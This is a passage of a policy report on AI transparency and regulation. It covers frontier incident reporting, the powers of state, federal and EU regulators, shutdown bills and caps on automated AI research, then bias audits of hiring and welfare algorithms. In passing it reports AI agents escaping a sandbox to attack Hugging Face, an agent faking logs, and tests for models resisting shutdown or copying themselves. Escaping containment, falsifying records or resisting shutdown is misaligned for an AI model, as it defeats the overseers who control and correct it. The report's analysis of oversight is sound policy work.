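This reply is persuasive for audits that judge whether a model is safe enough, but much weaker for audits of fact. Even without a mature science of AI risk, an auditor can find out whether a company ran a test, published the result it obtained, or had the monitoring it described, and can notice that a safety framework is ambiguous. An auditor who had reviewed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex would probably have asked whether the safeguards for internal deployment depended on long-range autonomy. OpenAI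 could then have settled the question before the release, when its answer would not also have determined whether it had broken the law.

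## Who receives the information and what they can do with it

Even an accurate disclosure has no effect unless someone understands it and acts on it. For example, OpenAI admitted in February 2026 that its monitoring had gaps, but there was no visible official response before the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor could not have fixed this lack of response, because the admission was already accurate.

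### How disclosure changes behaviour

The best-known theory of how disclosure works comes from *Full Disclosure* (2007), in which Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined 18 disclosure policies, most of them American. They use the term "targeted transparency" for rules that require particular organisations to publish particular facts for a specific purpose, such as making cars safer. In their theory, people use these facts to make different choices, and the organisation notices and changes its product or conduct in response.

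Fung, Graham and Weil argue that the information has to become part of the routine decisions of both the people who receive it and the organisation that discloses it. It must reach people while they are deciding, in a form they can easily use. Their reactions must then affect something the organisation's managers already watch, such as sales.

Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County fit this theory closely. Since 1998, restaurants have displayed a letter grade near the entrance. Diners see it while deciding whether to go in, understand it at once, and can eat elsewhere, and the owner notices the lost business. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene. It also credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness.

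Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the hospital result with better data and concluded that the evidence did not support it. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began. If an outbreak raises admissions from 100 to 125, they fall by 20% when it ends, with or without grading. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent effect. The re-analysis removes the best evidence that the grades kept people out of hospital, though it doesn't show that diners ignored the grades.

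The US Toxics Release Inventory is a closer parallel to frontier AI, because the people at risk are mostly not the company's customers. Congress created it in 1986, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories must report how much of each listed chemical they release every year, and the government publishes the figures. Reported releases fell by almost half from 1988 to 1999. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that publicly traded companies with reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Investors and journalists evidently read the data, even if few people living near the factories did.

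However, factories estimate their own releases, and other pollution rules tightened in the same years. When de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors, the readings did not always show the drops factories reported.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more pessimistic. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that mandated disclosure usually fails because people don't read it or lack the background knowledge to use it. Each new disclosure also leaves people with less attention for the others. Lawmakers keep adding more anyway, since disclosure looks cheap and provokes little opposition.

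The critique mainly targets disclosure meant to help ordinary people make unfamiliar choices, such as picking a mortgage. It applies strongly to the idea that chatbot users will study safety reports. Even a user who did might gain little by switching to a competitor, because a weapon made with the first company's model could still kill her. The readers who matter are those who can prepare for a danger or make it costly for the developer, including regulators, investors and large customers. They have more expertise than a mortgage borrower, but their attention is also limited.

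### Public and confidential reports

Publishing a report lets experts outside government look for problems in it. If each expert has a 10% chance of noticing a particular problem, and 20 read the report independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 88%. Real experts tend to miss the same things, so the true figure would be lower, but it would probably still be higher than a single official's chance.

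The public usually gets less than the full account because it could reveal trade secrets or unfixed flaws. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act doesn't require them to send that text to anyone, so officials may know no more than the public unless they ask for it.

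California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and California also exempts employees' reports under its whistleblower rules. California officials can pass these reports to legislators and the governor, but according to CalMatters, those copies may lack details that companies call trade secrets. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on the incidents without naming the models or developers.

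Anonymity works for NASA's aviation reports because their purpose is to warn other pilots. It works less well for putting pressure on a developer, since customers and investors can't react to an unnamed company. There are also so few frontier developers that readers may easily guess which one was involved, unless the state removes so much detail that nobody can learn from the report.

Delaying publication would often be better than permanent secrecy. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, generally gives a product's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A state could similarly keep an incident report confidential while companies repair the weakness it describes, then publish the report with the developer's name. Some information, such as instructions relevant to a biological weapon, should stay secret for longer.

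### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

Some warnings are useful mainly to people other than the developer and the regulator. If a model learns to break into the software that controls water pumps, water companies need to know. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a system for sharing warnings about capabilities that can help both attackers and defenders.

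The system has three roles. "Finders", such as developers and independent researchers, report evidence of a capability. A government "coordinator" sorts the reports and passes the important ones to "defenders", who analyse the danger and respond. In the water example, a cybersecurity agency could help utilities fix their software before the model's release, possibly using the same model to look for the flaws.

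IAPS recommends that Congress choose the coordinator and strengthen reporting duties, and that Congress or the president choose agencies to lead the defenders. Government, industry and outside experts would also agree on common terms for describing capabilities and ranking their urgency. Without these terms, one company might rate a risk "high" that another would rate "moderate", and the coordinator would waste time working out which report to read first.

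Under this arrangement, the coordinator doesn't have to prove that a developer broke a rule, so it could respond to lawful but dangerous developments. The arrangement would help most where defenders have a quick remedy. For example, they can patch a pump controller in days, but they can't quickly make people immune to a new pathogen. Spies would also have reason to target the coordinator's files, which would list dangerous capabilities before defences existed.

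*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) extends the design to models that companies use internally. Separate groups would handle cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each would agree in advance on immediate steps, such as cutting a system off from the network or revoking its access. The proposal starts as a voluntary pilot because neither of the two federal bodies Mehta suggests for the coordinator's role can require companies to report AI incidents.

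### The recipients and their powers

| Recipient | Information it can obtain | What it can do | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Review reports, alert other officials, publish anonymous summaries | Cannot fine a developer or stop a model |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Incident reports and developers' disclosure statements, from January 1, 2027 | Make rules and publish yearly reports | New and untested |
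| The federal centre, CAISSI | Whatever developers agree to share | Test models and advise | No power to compel developers |
| The EU AI Office | Frameworks, model reports, incident reports and answers to formal demands | Evaluate models, require fixes, and have models withdrawn from the EU market | Limited reach over models used only inside companies |

California's emergency office normally deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, so it has experience coordinating responses but not judging whether an agent's faked logs are an early sign of something worse. If it finds a breach, it has to rely on the attorney general to sue. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California Report, told CalMatters that SB 53's effectiveness would depend heavily on the agencies that enforce it and their resources.

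LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws also don't specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep. An investigator who arrives a month later may therefore find that the company has deleted the relevant logs on its normal schedule. Requiring developers to preserve logs after an incident would cost little and could be done before anyone settles how dangerous the incident was.

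New York chose a financial regulator, which already supervises banks and insurers. Its staff are used to reading companies' records and asking for more. The regulator will still need people who understand frontier models, and those people are scarce.

The federal centre has some of that expertise. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until it was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but explains that neither AI companies nor other federal officials have to listen to them. The administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June 2026.

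By November CAISSI had no permanent head and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political interference with findings, while others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre influence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders can't check for interference while the findings stay secret.

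The federal government can act forcefully without the centre. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them offline. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested at least one of them, but that rival advisers and business leaders shaped the decision and the test results had little influence on it. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* explains that the formal vetting scheme President Trump set up in June is voluntary. Federal officials therefore have some means to stop a release, but no public rule specifies which disclosures by developers would lead them to do so.

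The EU AI Office has the widest legal powers of the four. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to use them to demand documents, evaluate a model through its interface or source code, and fine its provider. If an evaluation raises serious concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's supply in the EU, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. A panel of independent scientists can send formal alerts, so a warning doesn't have to come from the developer.

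These powers are less useful against a model that never reaches the market. Mehta notes that the EU's rules largely don't cover tools that a company builds purely for its own use. If an American company keeps such a model on American servers, withdrawing its other products from Europe may pressure the company, but it won't shut down the model.

### Responses fixed in advance

An official who receives a warning may use up much of the lead time deciding what it means, what to do and whether the law allows it. Agreeing on the response beforehand saves some of that time and makes it harder for a company or government to explain away an inconvenient result.

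American banking law offers a precedent for requiring regulators to act on the information they receive. In the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the eventual losses grew. Since 1991, regulators have had to impose restrictions when a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs its losses, falls below fixed levels. If capital falls to 2% of assets, they must normally take over the bank within 90 days. But Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found in 2011 that these rules had not prevented heavy losses to the deposit insurance fund after the financial crisis. One reason was that capital tends to fall only after a bank is in trouble.

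AI regulators would face the same problem if they used injuries or financial damage as triggers. Mehta proposes an earlier measure based on a model's training compute *C*, its autonomy *A* and its reach into other systems *R*:

*compute at risk = C × A × R.*

Autonomy and reach are numbers from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models. A model with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2 would score a tenth of its training compute. Higher scores would bring tighter network isolation, fewer tools and more frequent audits. A model that crossed a preset threshold in a test for dangerous capabilities would face tighter controls immediately, whatever its score.

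The reach term is risky because a model in a perfect sandbox (an isolated test environment) would score zero. Mehta therefore sets a small minimum for highly capable models. OpenAI's agents would have had almost no reach by this measure until they escaped and attacked Hugging Face. For a model that is good at breaking out, the minimum needs to be large enough to require strong containment before testing begins.

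ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law, would require each developer's safety framework to state the conditions for stopping development or deployment. Work would also stop during any dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate. This could have delayed the release of GPT-5.3-Codex until OpenAI and a regulator agreed on what OpenAI's framework required. But the rule would need to specify whose objections count, or a competitor could stop a project just by objecting.

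Companies can design their tests to stay just below a fixed trigger. A trigger can also raise false alarms, so the first automatic response should be mild, such as a temporary limit on internal access. The response also has to come early. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. One of the five is the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, and a trigger that fires only after training has finished would be too late to prevent it.

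### California's recommendations

California may soon turn some of these ideas into law. In September 2026, after the break-ins, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. In response, the state's Government Operations Agency produced a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the emergency office and four outside experts.

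The central change described in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) is that the state would set minimum standards instead of letting companies set their own. Licensed evaluators would check compliance throughout training and deployment and give regulators their unredacted findings. This would give officials much more to act on than SB 53's summaries.

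Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report most critical incidents. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* gives the deadline for an imminent catastrophic risk as 24 hours. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says a developer would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face attack would clearly have qualified.

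Under a California proposal, the state could order a developer to shut down a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and the developer could not or would not contain the danger. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed. The emergency office would investigate afterwards.

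Developers would also have to prepare for a shutdown by planning with their cloud providers how to halt training, disable agents and cut off access. Independent testers would regularly check whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. This preparation may matter more than the power to order a shutdown, since an order is useless if the company doesn't know how to carry it out. According to Al Bayan, the state's report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers would be hard to stop.

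**Limits on automated AI research.** Every quarter, companies would report how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. Wiblin considers this the most important recommendation because he thinks AI could start doing essentially all the work of developing its successors as soon as summer 2027.

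If a company could spend only 10% of its computing power on automated research, it could still double the amount it spends by doubling its total. Efficiency gains would also weaken the limit. If they cut the computing power needed for the same work by a factor of 3 a year, they would offset a halving of the allowance in under eight months. That rate is the low end of the range Barnett cites for training. At a factor of 60, it would take about two months. As Wiblin points out, the law would also need a definition of AI research that companies couldn't avoid by relabelling the work. A cap could still gain time, but the state would have to keep revising it.

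The faster deadlines would save less time than they seem to. In the earlier invented example of a 137-day response, cutting reporting from 15 days to two and action from 30 to one would still leave 95 days, 78 of them for assessment. Evaluators who already worked inside the company could shorten the assessment, so the recommendations depend heavily on finding enough such evaluators.

Companies are likely to challenge a strong law in court. Wiblin expects objections based on free speech, due process, and California's reach beyond its borders. On due process, the Supreme Court held in 1908 that Chicago could seize and destroy rotten poultry without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. An emergency order to stop an AI model has a similar justification if the danger is imminent. California's reach is a harder issue. In 2023 the Court upheld the state's ban on selling pork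 from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were elsewhere. But that law regulated sales inside the state, whereas a company might train a model in Texas and never sell it in California.

None of the recommendations is binding yet. On November 23, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators return on December 7. In a regular session, they normally can't act on a new bill until the 31st day after its introduction unless three-quarters of a chamber waives the rule, so his timetable is very tight.

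His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act in January. Wiblin notes that Becerra's statement mentioned standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but not the cap on automated research. A law passed in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect on signing but needs two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats hold more than that, though a few defections could force them to weaken the bill. A law from a special session would need only a simple majority and take effect about three months after the session ended.

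### The bills in Congress

Several federal proposals would also let someone stop a dangerous model. They differ mainly in who decides.

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's recommendations | State officials, with court review | Awaiting legislation |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee as of September 2026 |
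| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | Introduced in the House on July 23, 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | A senator blocked fast passage on September 16, 2026 |
| ARI's blueprint | Senior federal officials, for 72 hours unless they ask a court for an extension | Proposal by an advocacy group |

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would require AI developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and undergo outside review. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a new under secretary for AI security could license the reviewers. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

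Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote the narrower AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would also let Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

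A bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, would require an AI kill switch but leave the company in charge of it. Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill's quick passage, asking whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better first and proposed a committee to study it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay.

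Paul's objection is a good reason to define the covered models carefully, but it is less persuasive against a bill limited to the most powerful systems. Congress can study the risks while developers build the controls. A better reason for caution is that officials could use a shutdown power to punish a company they dislike. The Mythos decision suggests that personal influence can outweigh technical advice. Published criteria and quick court review would reduce that risk, and ARI's 72-hour limit would require the government to justify a longer stop. Leaving shutdown decisions entirely to developers avoids political misuse, but it fails when a developer underestimates the danger or has too much to lose by stopping.

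Congress has moved slowly. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved a bill in June to establish the federal AI centre in law and authorise its funding. By mid-September, neither that bill nor the others in its package had reached the House floor. At the time, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined bill. All these bills will lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress begins in January. Any strong bill may also need enough votes to override a veto, since Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

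### Federal pre-emption of state law

Congress could also use pre-emption to stop the states from acting. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject altogether.

Obernolte and Trahan's wider draft, the Great American AI Act, would pre-empt state laws on how developers build models. The pre-emption would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that states could still regulate how people use AI and enforce general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws. According to Trahan's office, the bill would pre-empt California's training data law, AB 2013, and "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

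The case for a single national rule is reasonable. A developer trains one model for the whole country, and conflicting standards could leave it unable to comply with every state's law. Federal agencies can also combine company reports with classified intelligence, which a state emergency office may not be able to see. But the three state laws are already similar, so replacing them now would bring only modest savings. States have also moved faster than Congress, and pre-emption would remove their ability to respond if the federal agency were weak or unwilling to act.

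In Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Newsom asks Congress to adopt California's approach or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". ARI also favours a federal minimum. A developer that met it would automatically satisfy state rules that were no stricter, which would avoid duplicate paperwork. States could still demand more, so California could add a shutdown power, but developers could face different rules in different states.

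Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override California's rules with much weaker ones, because voters are hostile to AI. If he is right, the states will keep their powers for now. A broad federal ban on state AI rules would be especially damaging if it took effect before CAISSI or another federal body could require reports and act on them.

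## Fairness rules for systems that select and score people

A hiring tool can turn away too many women for years without anyone noticing, whereas a cyberattack on a power grid would be hard to miss. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to a company, and its screening software passes 60 of the men and 36 of the women on to an interview. If women had passed at the same rate as men, 24 more of them would have got an interview. None of the 164 rejected women can tell whether she would have been one of those 24, because she knows only her own result, and the software rejected 140 men too.

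Frontier disclosure rules aim to warn of rare, very large events. A biased hiring or credit tool harms many people, each to a smaller degree, and has often done so for some time before anyone measures it. Regulators need totals for each group rather than predictions, and usually only the employer or its software supplier has those totals. The longer the delay, the more people the tool treats unfairly.

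Lawmakers use four main kinds of disclosure:

- A notice tells a person that software will help to make a decision about them, or has already done so.
- A published bias audit compares the system's results for different groups, such as sexes or races.
- An impact assessment is a written account, usually by the organisation using the system, of whom it might harm and how the organisation will limit that harm.
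- A public register lists in one place the systems that companies or public bodies use.

A notice can help someone correct a mistake in their file or request a human review. But even a perfect notice would not show a rejected woman how the other 399 applicants fared. For that, she needs the group totals, which only the bias audit has to include.

### How a bias audit works

The main figure in an American bias audit is the impact ratio, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues explain in *Auditing the Audits* (2025):

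*impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.*

In the example, the software selects 60 of 200 men, or 30%, and 36 of 200 women, or 18%. The women's impact ratio is 0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.60. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The software would have needed to select 48 women to reach 0.8. The guideline is a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate, not the legal test for discrimination.

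The ratio does not reflect how many people applied. If the software picked 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio would be 0.67, but picking one more woman and one fewer man would bring it to 1. If 200 of each applied and the software treated men and women alike, a gap as wide as 60 men to 36 women would arise by chance only about once in 200 times.

Many tools produce a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, New York City's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but the employer may use a different cut-off. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is then 1. If the employer interviews only the top 40 applicants, and they are 28 men and 12 women, the ratio is 0.43.

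### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). Local Law 144, which the city enacted in late 2021, took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must:

- have an independent auditor test the tool every year for differences by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two
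- publish a summary of the latest audit on its website
- tell candidates that it will use the tool

Candidates can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so the company in the example could publish its ratio of 0.60 and keep using the software, though it might face a claim under other discrimination laws. The idea was that job seekers would avoid biased employers, who would then want fairer tools. Avoiding an employer is hard for someone who needs a job, especially since nobody has to publish a bias audit of the human recruiters who might assess applicants instead.

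The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool.

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

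These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might be hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are violating the law. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere, which complies with the law but does not help applicants in other cities.

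Some evidence suggests that employers withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but people who work in the auditing industry told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that level. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the study began. A company's lawyers might well recommend withholding a bad audit, because a full year of the maximum daily fine comes to $547,500 for one violation, and a discrimination suit that used the published audit as evidence could cost far more.

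Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found that 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure of nine low ratios in 386, because a single audit can contain 23 ratios: two for the sexes, seven for racial and ethnic groups, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being low, about 42% of audits with all 23 ratios would include a low one. The 53% finding also shows that some employers publish unfavourable figures.

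The favourable ratios are often less certain than they look, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the software in the example also assessed 50 people who didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 36 ÷ 250, or 14.4%, and the impact ratio 0.48. If it selected them all, the rate would be 86 ÷ 250, or 34.4%, and the ratio 1.15. Gerchick and colleagues used this method to calculate that 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. The method makes the extreme assumption that everyone with missing data belongs to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

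Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so an audit might reveal little about how the employer that posts it treats its own applicants. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores come out about the same for every group, so such an audit would be very unlikely to find bias even if the real tool were biased.

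### Enforcement that waits for complaints

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law in its first two years. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

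The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. The companies came from lists of employers known to have posted audits, so neither review could show whether any employer that had posted nothing was violating the law.

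The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly and check audits more carefully. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt write that the law allows such proactive enforcement, though their firm, DCI, sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no proactive investigatory powers, but the department needs no special power to read an employer's website.

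Complaints are a poor way to find this kind of harm. A woman rejected by the software in the example has no reason to call a hotline, because she doesn't know that men did better. Better complaint handling will therefore help mainly with breaches that one person can see, such as missing notices. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) does require a study of how these tools affect employees.

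### When researchers named the companies

Published test results have sometimes led to quick improvements. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The systems' error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test to see how the companies had responded. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the three companies named in the first study, had all released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group.

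This is fairly good evidence that naming companies made a difference, though Amazon and Kairos might have started further behind, since the first round of tests didn't include them. *Gender Shades* also differed from Local Law 144 in ways that probably helped. The researchers chose the companies and tested them all on the same photographs, so the companies couldn't opt out and anyone could compare the scores. The companies could also fix the problem by improving their products, without admitting that they had broken a law.

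The improvement did not extend to every company. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon and Microsoft had released new versions in response to audits, but that Clarifai, whose gender classifier had not been publicly audited, showed notably larger differences between groups. Amazon's and Clarifai's systems guessed people's ages only slightly better than chance. Companies seem to fix what someone has measured and published, so the choice of test matters a great deal.

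Researchers can't easily repeat this method with hiring software. They could test the face-analysis systems by buying access and submitting photographs, but a hiring tool's effects depend on who applies and how the employer uses the scores. Outsiders need the employer's records to measure those effects, which is the best argument for a legal duty to publish those records.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

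Governments score people too. In 2019, the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of people who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

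The public learned of the pattern from journalists, members of parliament and a lawyer for some of the families, rather than from a routine disclosure, and only after most of the harm had happened. The exposure eventually led to a correction, but it came years too late for many families. Fraud accusations averaged about 5,800 a year, so a yearly table of accusations and successful appeals by nationality might have revealed a pattern in the first year.

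### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system, Smart Check, for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city began designing it in 2019 and continued after a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a national fraud-detection system, in 2020. Smart Check gave each applicant a risk score using 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits. It left out nationality, sex and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. Its designers chose a type of model that makes it fairly easy to see how each characteristic affects the score.

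The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It defined fairness as wrongly flagging people from different groups at similar rates. The first version failed this test because it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they had the opposite bias.

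| Who decided | Groups more likely to be wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Model after correction | Neither Dutch nor non-Dutch nationals |
| Live pilot, 2023 | Dutch nationals, women and, as journalists later found, applicants with children |

To correct the first model, the data scientists reweighted the training data, giving less weight to past cases in which applicants with a non-Western nationality had made significant errors and more weight to similar cases involving Western nationals. This worked in testing but not in the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 real applications. Some of the new bias may have been due to chance, given the small numbers, but the model also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the right ones. In November 2023 the city ended the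 project, which had cost roughly €500,000.

Internal testing worked well here because the results reached an official who could stop the project before the city used the model on everyone. Public disclosure worked less well. The city council learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start. An advisory council that included welfare recipients had known since 2021 and told the city to drop the idea. Its members persuaded the city to remove age and some other variables, but the city still went ahead.

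The city also listed Smart Check on the Dutch Algorithm Register, the national register of government algorithms. The entry, titled *Researchworthiness* in English and last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use. But it still describes the model as fairer and more effective than caseworkers and doesn't mention the pilot's results, so a reader could easily conclude that the city had retired a successful tool. Journalists learned much more through a public records request, which gave them several versions of the model and data on its results. They used these to find the bias against parents, which the city had not tested for.

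Registers can also be incomplete. New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026), so if an agency lists none, a reader can't tell whether it has none or didn't report the tools it uses.

Stopping Smart Check didn't remove the bias from Amsterdam's welfare system, because the city went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. If rules require bias figures only for software, an organisation could abandon a tool that is fairer than the people it would replace. Amsterdam could compare the two only because it had measured bias in both, though its pilot didn't show that Smart Check was fairer.

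### Colorado retreats to notices

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law applies from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it.

Colorado's original act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care and required yearly impact assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops both requirements but still requires disclosure and record-keeping. If a system contributes to a decision against someone, the company using it must explain the decision and tell the person how to find out what data the system used. The person can also ask for a human review, according to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado’s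 Repeal and Replacement*. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the new approach to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which gives Americans rights over their credit reports. That model helps correct errors in one person's file, such as a loan wrongly marked as unpaid, but it is much weaker against group bias, because a biased system can reject someone whose data are correct.

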